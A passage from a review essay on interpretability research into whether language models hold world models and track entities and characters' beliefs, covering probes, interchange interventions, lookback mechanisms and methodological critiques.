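The scores fell in every case, so the hidden states probably contain more than a list of commands, though it is hard to say how much more. The drop is larger when all commands change, but that version may be harder. Only two of the five original commands turn the robot, whereas four of the five do under the new meanings, so a probe working from a list has more turns to count. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the drop is then only about 2 to 6 points. Some of the information the probe still recovers after the swap could come from the model's record of the robot, since the new path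 mirrors the old one unless an obstacle blocks it.

The original probes may also have had a small advantage, because the training texts show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. But in most comparisons the gap widened as the model learned to write correct programs, which a fixed difference in difficulty would not easily explain.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also predict well without a coherent record of the world behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99 percent of positions, so making legal moves is not evidence that a model tracks where the discs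 are.

They propose two stricter tests. The compression test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. In a longer version of the letter story, for example, Ben might put the letter straight into his coat, or leave it in a drawer first and then move it to his coat. A model that tracks the letter should allow Ana to find it in the same place either way. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states, and checks whether the model distinguishes continuations that are possible after only one of them.

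Vafa and colleagues trained models on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions. A model trained on shortest routes nearly always chose a legal turn and found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the model's hidden state 91 percent of the time. But the model passed the compression test in only 10 percent of cases, while a model trained on random walks passed in 50 percent. A street map reconstructed from the second model's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

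These faults made the shortest-route model poor at handling detours. When the researchers replaced about one in ten of its turns with another legal turn, only 8 percent of its routes were valid. The random-walk model handled the same detours almost perfectly.

The compression test is strict, and the scores depend on the cutoff the researchers choose. A model fails on a pair of sequences if any of 30 continuations sampled after one sequence includes a turn to which the model gives a probability below 1 percent after the other. With a cutoff of 0.01 percent, the random-walk model's score rises to 79 percent, and the model still distinguishes different states well. The shortest-route model scores only 36 percent even at that setting, so the cutoff alone doesn't explain its low score.

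Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 98 percent on compression. The one trained on championship games scored zero, although probes had read the board from its states with only about 9 percent error. A model probably learns the rules better from random games because they include many moves that no good player would make. Published stories are more like championship games, because authors choose events for a purpose. Othello-GPT's best results may therefore not carry over to models trained on fiction.

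Similar gaps appear elsewhere. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles in a set but passed the compression test on only 21 percent. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, describes another model that predicted planetary orbits accurately but had not learned Newtonian physics.

### How far this answers the argument from form

Othello-GPT shows that a model trained only to predict sequences can learn and use a structure that the sequences never display. That counts against the idea that such training produces only surface correlations. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the board in Othello-GPT consists entirely of relations among moves. Nothing in the experiment connects a token such as "E6" to a square on a real board, as their definition of meaning requires.

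The robot programs come closer to Bender and Koller's example of the Java learner, except that Jin and Rinard's texts include inputs and outputs. The model learned to use these clues through next-token prediction, without being built to recognise them, so the special design that Bender and Koller had in mind seems unnecessary. Their claim about text without such clues still stands.

The Manhattan results show that fluent output and an accurate probe are both compatible with a poor model of the world, and the same is true of a fluent story. But the results are not evidence for Bender and Koller's principle, since the random-walk model learned a good deal from form alone.

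### Information states in text

Ordinary language describes events less regularly than a list of moves does. Much of the later work on ordinary language responds to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, in which Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for what linguists call an information state, the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. After the first sentence of the letter story, the letter is in the desk in some of the possible situations and elsewhere in others, so the statement "the letter is in the desk" is *unknown*. After the second sentence, assuming nobody else has touched the letter, that statement is *false* and "the letter is in Ben's coat" is *true*.

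An information state can therefore be written as a list of statements, each marked true, false or unknown. To recover the list from hidden states, Li, Nye and Andreas built a probe with three parts:

1. The proposition embedder turns a statement into a vector. It writes the statement in English, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", runs it through the language model, and averages the resulting hidden states.
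2. The localiser chooses which hidden states of the main text to examine, such as those at the words that first describe the second beaker, and averages them.
3. The classifier compares the two vectors and decides whether the statement is true.

They used two datasets. Alchemy texts list the contents of seven beakers and then give instructions written by people, such as to pour one beaker into another, mix a beaker or drain it. TextWorld texts are transcripts of a computer-generated adventure game, in which a player explores rooms and handles objects such as keys and chests. For Alchemy, the classifier scores each possible statement about a beaker and picks the highest:

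score = e · (Wh + b)

Here e is the statement's vector, h is the averaged hidden state, and W and b are the numbers the probe learns. The TextWorld classifier is similar but chooses among true, false and unknown.

The language models were BART and T5, two fairly small models from 2019 and 2020. Both have an encoder that reads the text in both directions, so the hidden states at a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later, unlike those in a GPT-type model. The researchers first trained each model further on the dataset's texts, without labels for the state of the world, and then froze its weights.

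The table gives the results in percent. An entity counts as correct only if the probe is right about every statement about it, and a whole state counts as correct only if every entity is correct. In TextWorld, pairs of entities count too.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
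| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART without the further training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Trained only on the dataset's texts | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained model | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

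The probes beat every baseline, but by less than their raw scores suggest. In Alchemy, T5 scores 75.5 percent, about 11 points above an untrained model. The whole-state scores are much lower because a state counts as correct only if every part of it is correct. A probe that is right about each of seven beakers 75.5 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all seven right only 14 percent of the time.

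Pretraining on general text made the largest difference and accounted for most of what the probe found in T5. In Alchemy, a model trained only on the dataset's texts did no better than guessing that nothing had changed, while T5 scored 74.1 percent without training on them.

The location of the information depended on the dataset. In Alchemy, the probe could read a beaker's contents from the words describing that beaker, especially the colour word, but hardly at all from those describing other beakers. In TextWorld, it could read an object's state almost as well from mentions of a different object chosen at random; with T5, the score fell only from 94.6 to 93.2 percent. Perhaps the model spreads information about a scene across all the objects in it, or the scenes are so alike that one object often reveals the state of another.

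### Emptying two beakers

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote pairs of Alchemy texts with the same opening description. The final instruction empties the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They kept the hidden states from the first text but replaced those at the description of the second beaker with the matching states from the other text. This is called an interchange intervention.

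Neither text leaves both beakers empty, but if the hidden states record the contents, the model should now treat both as empty and not generate instructions to pour from, drain or mix either one. After the replacement, T5's next instruction fit two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two original texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

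This is fairly good evidence that the models use something stored at the beaker's description. It is weaker evidence that they store the beaker's full contents, because the experiment involved only emptying. A marker meaning "drained" would have the same effect, even if the model had no record of the liquid's amount or colour.

### The cases that require tracking

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) showed that most of the Alchemy examples are too easy to test tracking. In 62.7 percent of cases, the beaker's contents are the same as at the start. In many others the beaker ends up empty, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. Only 12.4 percent of the cases require combining the initial contents with later changes. The probe was right in 86.8 percent of the easy cases and 3.1 percent of the rest.

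The error analysis by Li, Nye and Andreas fits this explanation. Whenever the probe on BART was wrong about a beaker, it reported either the initial contents or an empty beaker. But a BART decoder trained to write out the final state got the whole state right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.6 percent for the linear probe and zero for a decoder working from an untrained model. BART's hidden states may therefore contain much more information than a linear probe can read, although such a powerful decoder could also do some of the tracking itself.

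Kim and Schuster designed a harder test of models' answers. A text describes what is in each of seven boxes and then lists up to 12 operations, such as "Move the book into Box 2". The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". No single word reveals the answer, and any of the objects could plausibly be in any box. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not track changes to the boxes, but the GPT-3.5 models, which had trained on code as well as prose, could. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) later found that additional training on code helps on the same task.

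The test format may partly explain why prose alone seemed not to be enough. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models on short, readable narratives in which people move objects between places. They compared the probability a model gave to the right final location with the probability it gave to a wrong one. A model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and models with around 70 billion parameters were almost perfect. Replacing the objects with invented words made little difference.

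When people had to write the location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2 percent for one object in one place to 65 percent for three objects moving among three places. They had 40 seconds to read each story and could not look back once the question appeared, whereas a model keeps the states of every earlier token.

Working out where an object ended up in the narratives is also simpler than working out what a box contains. A model may need only the last passage in which someone moves the object, whereas for a box it has to check everything that went in or came out. A model could therefore score highly on the narratives by looking up the answer at the end.

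### Updating the world or looking back

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model updates its record of the world as it reads or waits until it reaches the question. They used the boxes task and mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 Meta model trained on a large amount of code. If the model updates as it reads, its hidden state should contain every object's location by the end of the text. If it waits, the state should contain only what the question requires.

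Tang and colleagues probed the last token of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. Another set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question, and was right nearly 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Tang and colleagues also looked for up-to-date box contents at the end of each operation but did not find them. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts all at once, when the question makes clear which box is relevant.

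The way the model handles removals supports this. Given the instruction "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model seems to attach a tag to the word "jar" that makes it less likely to name the jar later. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag from the hidden state at "jar", the model began to list the jar again. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. The tag therefore marks the jar as removed without identifying the box it was removed from.

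In the standard test this causes no errors, because there is only one of each object and nothing returns after it has been removed. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on other texts, and it did. An instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 should have no effect if the hat is in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B then omitted the hat from Box 3's contents 84 percent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49 percent of the time. When an object was removed and then put in another box, CodeLlama-13B omitted it 62 percent of the time and the larger model only 1 percent. Erasing the tag corrected many of the errors with the hat but only about a quarter of CodeLlama's errors with returned objects, probably because the correct answer also depends on which operation came last.

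These predictions are persuasive because they came from the model's internal activity and concerned mistakes that earlier tests could not reveal. The evidence against continuous updating is less complete. Linear probes can miss information, as the first probes of Othello-GPT did, and tracking seven arbitrary boxes is of little use to a model until the text indicates which one matters. A model might treat an object that drives the plot, such as Ana's letter, differently, but the boxes task can't show whether it does.

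### Following a football through a story

A probe that reads one hidden state at a time will miss facts that are spread over several sentences, so Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried to recover the whole course of a story. The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple computer-generated texts in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. Liu ran them through Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B and saved the hidden state at the end of each sentence. A program supplied the correct locations after every sentence.

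A linear probe trained to report each object's location directly was right 42.0 percent of the time. Liu then split the problem in two. One decoder predicts where each person is, another predicts who is holding each object, and a fixed rule combines their answers:

O(t) = P(H(t), t) if someone is holding the object

O(t) = O(t − 1) if nobody is

Here O(t) is the object's location after sentence t, H(t) is the person holding it, and P(H(t), t) is that person's location. A carried object moves with its carrier, and an object that nobody is carrying stays where it was. The table tracks a football through a short story of this kind.

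| Sentence | Mary is in | Football held by | Rule puts football in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | Kitchen | Nobody | Unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
| John went to the office. | Kitchen | Mary | Kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | Garden | Mary | Garden |
| Mary put down the football. | Garden | Nobody | Garden |
| Mary went to the bedroom. | Bedroom | Nobody | Garden |

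The football moves in the fourth sentence, although the sentence doesn't mention it. Mary moves again in the last sentence, but the football stays in the garden because she is no longer carrying it.

The rule alone did not help much. When a small neural network predicted people and holders from each sentence's hidden state separately, accuracy on the objects' locations was only 46.2 percent. Liu then let the decoder take account of the order of the sentences. For each person or object, it chooses the sequence of states y with the highest total score:

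score = Σ u_t(y_t) + Σ [A(y_{t−1}, y_t) + B_t(y_{t−1}, y_t)]

The first term, u_t, measures how well a state fits the hidden state at sentence t. A scores each possible change from one sentence to the next and is the same throughout the story, so it can express a general tendency for people to stay where they are. B_t also scores changes, but it depends on the current hidden state. After "Mary went to the garden", it can favour a move to the garden for Mary and no move for John. (The full formula also has a score for the starting state.)

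| Decoder, all using the update rule except the first | Accuracy on object locations (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, locations read directly | 42.0 |
| Each sentence read separately | 46.2 |
| With A only | 67.4 |
| With A and B_t | 98.1 |
| With A and B_t, using only the story so far | 97.3 |
| With A and B_t, word vectors in place of hidden states | 98.5 |

The decoder is 98.1 percent accurate when it can use later sentences to decide what happened earlier, and 97.3 percent accurate when it can't, so the high accuracy doesn't depend on hindsight.

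The last row, the most important, is a control in which Liu replaced the hidden states with the vectors that the model assigns to the words of the current sentence before any processing. These vectors contain nothing about the rest of the story, yet the decoder did just as well with them. The decoder needs only the event from each sentence, such as Mary going to the garden or picking up the football. It can then carry her location forward, while the update rule moves the football. The high score is therefore compatible with hidden states that record only the event in each sentence, with the decoder doing all the tracking.

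The results for separate sentences are more informative about the model itself. If the state at each full stop contained everyone's current location in an easily readable form, the small network should have found it, but it was right about people's locations only 50.9 percent of the time. Adding the transition scores raised this to 98.7 percent. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task. The model may still be able to track Mary, because attention can reach the sentence that says where she went.

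Liu acknowledges that accurate decoding doesn't prove that the model keeps such a record, and suggests interventions and more natural stories as the next step. Even a small change to the sentences would make it harder for the decoder to succeed on its own. For example, "She left it there" doesn't identify the person, the object or the room, so the decoder would have to get these from earlier sentences or from the model's own processing of the story.

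## Interventions on what characters believe

To predict where Ana will look for her letter, a model needs a record of what she believes, kept separate from its record of where things actually are.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such records in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They used BigToM, a collection of short test stories about belief. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story. The researchers trained linear probes on the output of each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was.

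Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, most probes did no better than chance, but those on a group of middle-layer heads exceeded 80 percent accuracy. Simple wording cues can't easily explain that accuracy. Noor would accept "oat milk" if she missed the swap and "almond milk" if she saw it, so the right label depends on both the milk named in the statement and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe with only a separate signal for each of these facts could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 percent.

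Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads toward cases where the character believes a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33 to 66 percent, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 percent. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect.

Part of the gain could come from steering the model toward the outdated answer regardless of the story. But Mistral also got both versions of a story right more often, in 58 percent of cases instead of 31, and steering that is the same for both versions gives the model no information about which one it is reading. The model probably already had some information about what Noor saw, and the steering let that information affect the answer. In DeepSeek-7B, the same figure rose only from 37 to 38 percent, so the steering mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

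### Swapping states to test an algorithm

Steering can show that a direction affects the answer, but it reveals little about the steps between story and answer. To study those steps, researchers use interchange interventions, like the one that made a model treat two beakers as empty. The full method works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the model's answers, and name its intermediate results.
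2. Choose two matched stories, an original and a counterfactual, in which one of those intermediate results differs.
3. Run the model on the counterfactual story and save the hidden state that supposedly holds the result.
4. Run the model on the original story, put the saved state in place of the matching one, and record the answer.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and see what answer it predicts.

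Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[M(o, h ← h_c) = A(o, v ← v_c)]

Here n is the number of pairs, M is the model, A is the algorithm and o is the original story. The hidden state h is set to h_c, its value in the counterfactual story, and the algorithm's intermediate result v is also set to its value in that story. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so 60 matches in 80 pairs give an IIA of 75 percent.

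If the answers match for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts how the model behaves both normally and when someone alters its internal states. In practice, researchers test a limited set of swaps and usually accept imperfect agreement.

### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied this method to stories about two characters. Researchers can rarely change one detail in existing test stories without making the rest incoherent, so the team wrote its own set, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no belief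 about it.

The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered about 95 percent of these questions correctly. The researchers repeated the experiments on the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Prakash and colleagues hypothesize that the model first gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob's ID marks him as the first character and would be the same if he had another name, and beer's ID marks it as the first drink. The model then uses these IDs in an operation they call a lookback, which begins by copying an ID to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside some stored information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model may need that information. An attention head then matches the pointer to the address and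 copies the payload to the later token.

This uses the ordinary machinery of attention. The weight that a head gives to an earlier token is proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where q is a vector computed from the later token's hidden state, k is one computed from the earlier token's, and d is their length. If the pointer shapes q and the address shapes k so that the two line up, the head attends mainly to the token with the payload.

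The hypothesis involves three lookbacks:

| Lookback | Pointer | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | IDs of the character and object in the question | The same IDs, stored at the word for the drink | The drink's ID |
| Answer | The drink's ID | The same ID, stored at the word for the drink | The drink itself |
| Visibility | A label for who can see whom | The same label, stored at the sentence about visibility | Probably the ID of the character being watched |

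Suppose the model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. The question supplies the IDs "first character" and "first object". The binding lookback finds the drink stored with both IDs and retrieves its own ID, "first drink", which the answer lookback uses to retrieve "beer". If the question is about the cup instead, the IDs are "first character" and "second object", which match no drink, and the right answer is "unknown".

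A model processes the story before it receives the question, so storing labelled information and retrieving it later makes sense. In the boxes task, CodeLlama also seemed to gather the relevant facts only after it received the question.

### Coffee, tea and beer

The most persuasive experiment concerns the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is coffee, the second drink. In the counterfactual story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different. She fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is tea, the first drink.

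Prakash and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the counterfactual prompt and substituted it into the run on the original prompt. Swaps made after layer 56 changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 pairs. This result is weak evidence about the algorithm, because near the end of the model this state largely determines the next word. Any model that gave the right answers would probably show the same effect, whatever method it used.

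Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap consistently changed the answer to beer. Beer is the wrong answer for both stories and doesn't appear in the counterfactual one, so the swapped state can't have carried it over. The algorithm predicts this answer because, at these layers, the state should contain only the pointer "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. The model must have used the swapped state to look up the drink in the original story, which a swap that only copies an answer can't show.

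Another possible explanation is that the swap simply damaged the model's record of the right answer. The original story contains only two drinks, so beer would then be the obvious alternative. The consistency of the result counts against this, since a damaged state might also have led to "unknown". The researchers also found evidence of the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B on stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, where damage alone would not favour the predicted drink over the other wrong one.

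### Locating the other steps

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the two sentences about drinks without changing the words or the question. They then replaced the state at "beer" in the original story with the state at "beer" in the reordered one, and did the same for "coffee". This swap should make the model find the wrong drink if the states contain ordering IDs, but have no effect if they contain only the words' meanings. The model did find the wrong drink, and the effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

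In another test, the researchers swapped the states at the characters and objects, where the IDs originate. As the algorithm predicted, the swap alone had little effect, because it changed the pointer and the address together and they still matched. When the researchers also held the states at the drinks fixed, only the pointer could change, and the model switched to the other drink. This worked between layers 20 and 34.

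The visibility lookback applies to stories that add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The counterfactual story changes whether the character in the question can see the other one, and the predicted answer changes from "unknown" to a drink. Swapping the states at the visibility sentence produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and swapping the states at the later tokens produced it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the change occurred only when both sets of states were swapped together.

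Prakash and colleagues conclude that the pointer and address must match in the middle layers. This conclusion is less convincing than the beer result because a model that gradually copied the information forward over several layers could show a similar gap. They also say that two characters are too few to establish exactly what the payload contains.

### Knowledge, ignorance and error

No character in the CausalToM stories holds a false belief. Each character fills one container, and nobody changes its contents afterward, so a character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. When the characters can't see each other, a record of who filled which container is enough to determine what each one believes. Ana's situation is harder because her belief about the letter used to be true but is now false.

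BigToM does include false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues report preliminary evidence that Llama-3-70B handles its stories much as it handles those in CausalToM. A swap at the last token redirected the model to the other possible answer in layers 33 to 51, and copied the counterfactual answer after layer 59. These ranges are close to those in CausalToM. They couldn't repeat every experiment because the BigToM stories don't allow all the necessary changes.

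The templates also make the meaning of an ordering ID ambiguous. The first character always handles the first object and the first drink, so the ID "first drink" could equally mean "the drink in the first action". In a longer story, Ben might handle five objects across three scenes, and it isn't clear how the model would number them. With three characters, none of the three models consistently answered the questions in which some characters could see others.

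All the main experiments used questions the model answered correctly. This is sensible for studying how a successful method works, but it leaves Harding's criterion of misrepresentation untested. When a model gives a wrong answer about Bob, the swaps so far can't show whether it followed a wrong pointer or used some other method. Smaller models may not use lookbacks reliably, if at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 72 percent of the questions correctly without visibility sentences and 31 percent with them.

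### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Sahin and colleagues studied false beliefs directly and compared them with outdated photographs and outdated copies of Python lists. In one false-belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching photograph story, someone photographs the truck before it moves. In the Python task, setting `b = a.copy()` makes `b` a separate copy of the list `a`, so `b` keeps its old contents when `a` changes later. If the program sets `b = a` instead, both names refer to the same list, and `b` changes too.

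The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. They took pairs of prompts, replaced the output of one head at the last token with its output from the other prompt, and measured the effect:

s = (ℓ*_new − ℓ*_old) − (ℓ_new − ℓ_old)

Here ℓ is a logit, the score the model gives an answer before converting scores to probabilities. "Old" is the correct answer to the unaltered prompt, "new" is the answer the swap should favour, and the asterisk marks scores after the swap. A positive s means the head moved the model toward the new answer.

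Some pairs differed only in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. Others differed only in the answer, and a third group differed in both. In the belief stories, the heads that responded to whether the belief was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two patterns of effects were weakly correlated, at 0.21.

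When both properties changed, the effects across all the heads correlated at 0.98 with the sum of the two separate patterns, compared with 0.81 for the mismatch pattern alone and 0.72 for the answer pattern alone. In Google's Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the sum was 0.99. This suggests that the model works in two fairly independent steps, first detecting whether the old or the current value is relevant and then retrieving it.

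The next comparison is between tasks. The table gives the correlation between the heads' effects in each pair of tasks.

| Tasks | When the mismatch changes | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The mismatch pattern for beliefs resembles the one for Python more than the one for photographs, even though the belief stories share far more wording with the photograph stories. Only 49 heads had a statistically reliable effect when the mismatch changed in the belief stories, so the correlations depend heavily on a few heads with large effects.

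Sahin and colleagues then steered 22 of the mismatch heads. For each task, they computed the average difference between a head's outputs on outdated and up-to-date cases, then added this direction while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with a random direction of the same size, the direction from the belief stories moved the model 20.9 logits toward the alternative answer, the one from photographs 23.2, and the one from Python 15.6. The directions transferred less strongly to the other tasks. On Python questions, for example, the belief direction had 36 percent of the effect of the Python direction.

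These shifts are large, but they don't show how many answers changed. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the hidden state just before the retrieval heads. On false-belief stories, this moved the scores by an average of 13.5 logits, yet accuracy fell only from 97 to 94 percent, presumably because the model already strongly preferred the right answer. On true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 93 to 64 percent, compared with 86 percent after a change in a random direction.

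Word order is a possible confound. The outdated answer in the belief and photograph stories is always the location mentioned first, so heads that tracked order of mention would look like heads that detect a mismatch. The Python programs separate these two explanations. The outputs of the mismatch heads varied mainly with whether the program had copied the list, and much less with the position of the item in question. Swapping those outputs still affected the answer when the correct answer had the same position in both programs.

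### Does a general mechanism count against understanding characters?

If a model uses the same heads for Alice's belief and for a Python list, one could conclude that it doesn't understand Alice as a person. The heads apparently do the same job whether the outdated record is someone's belief or a photograph. Human brains seem to work differently, since one region responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

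But a false belief and an old photograph both preserve a state of the world that has since changed, and a reader has to keep that state separate from the current one to follow Ana's mistake. Reuse is also evidence against the suspicion that models only memorise Sally and Anne stories, because a template for those stories would be of little use for lists in Python. Sahin and colleagues note that a very abstract template remains possible because their prompts are so regular.

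The shared signal is therefore better seen as one component of understanding a character. It indicates that an old value is relevant, but not whose value it is. Lookbacks could tie the value to a particular character. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal selects the old or current value and a lookback retrieves it. They add that two possible answers are too few to distinguish a pointer from a simple bias toward one location. A story in which Ana, Ben and a third person each think the letter is in a different place would be a better test.

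Their method could also have missed processing that is specific to minds. The three tasks give very different evidence that something is out of date. Alice drives out of sight, the photographer takes the picture too early, and the program contains `.copy()`. The model has to convert each of these into the same signal. If it has learned that people believe what they last saw, it would need that knowledge for the conversion. The conversion probably begins while the model is reading the story, so swaps at the last token after the question would mostly show its result.

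### Effects through dormant pathways

An intervention can also change an answer through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raise this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for swaps that replace only part of a state, such as its value along one direction.

They illustrate it with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. For an input x, the network computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is then:

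output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

With an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we swap in the value from an input of 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Their sum rises from 1 to 5, so each increases by 2, and the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, because the swap has used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂. This makes it look as if we have found where the network stores its input, even though h₃ still holds 1.

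Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the final name in sentences where, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone milk, so the answer is "Mary". Swapping the whole activity of one multilayer perceptron slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but swapping a single direction within it weakened that preference by 47 percent. The reduction was only 13.5 percent once the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. A direction in the hidden state passed the same check, its effect falling only from 141 to 128 percent.

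Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good explanations. Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal in the tiny network, but when they removed the part of the h₃ direction that can't affect the output, the swap from 1 to 5 produced only 1.8. They also consider the GPT-2 result a failure to find anything, because the suspicious direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such partial shifts matter because several components contribute to the choice of name.

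The reply shows that the check can't settle the matter by itself, but the tiny network is still a good reason for caution. The concern applies most to the steering results, since adding a direction can produce states that no story would. It applies much less to the beer result, because Prakash and colleagues got the same answer when they swapped the entire hidden state, which left no part of the old state to be inconsistent with the new one. Sahin and colleagues likewise replaced each head's whole output when they measured its effect, so their correlations are safer evidence than the sizes of their steering effects.

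### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A more general criticism concerns how researchers match an algorithm to a model. An intermediate result such as "first drink" may be spread across many numbers in a hidden state, so researchers often learn an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the state to put the result in a part of its own. They swap that part and then reverse the map. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

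Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. They mainly assume that every input produces a different hidden state and that every possible output has a hidden state that produces it. A sufficiently complex map can then identify the input from its state, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose a state that makes the network give that answer. The computation then happens in the map rather than the network, as it can with an overly powerful probe.

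Their experiments show that this can happen. They used the task with Mary, John and the milk, and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a complex map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

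Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new examples. The complex map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the training sentences. They suggest requiring an alignment to generalise before treating it as an explanation.

The main belief results largely avoid this problem. Swapping an entire hidden state requires no map, so there is nothing to overfit, and Prakash and colleagues used only linear methods to find the smaller parts of the state that hold each ID. It is less certain that the results generalise. The pointer appeared at similar layers in CausalToM and BigToM, but in significantly different parts of the hidden state. The model may use one algorithm but store its intermediate results differently for different kinds of story, or the parts found in CausalToM may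 be partly specific to its templates.

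## Disabling components that respond to narrative text

The belief experiments tested precise hypotheses on short stories, most of them built from templates. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, started from a much broader property, how much a passage of ordinary prose resembles a story. They looked for components that become more active as this resemblance increases, switched them off (ablation), and measured what changed.

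### Scoring narrativity

In narratology, a text's narrativity is the degree to which it has the properties of a narrative. The scale in this study derives from David Herman's *Basic Elements of Narrative* (2009), which lists four elements of a typical narrative: someone tells it on a particular occasion, it leads the audience to infer a sequence of particular events, those events disrupt a world with human or human-like agents, and it conveys what living through the events is like.

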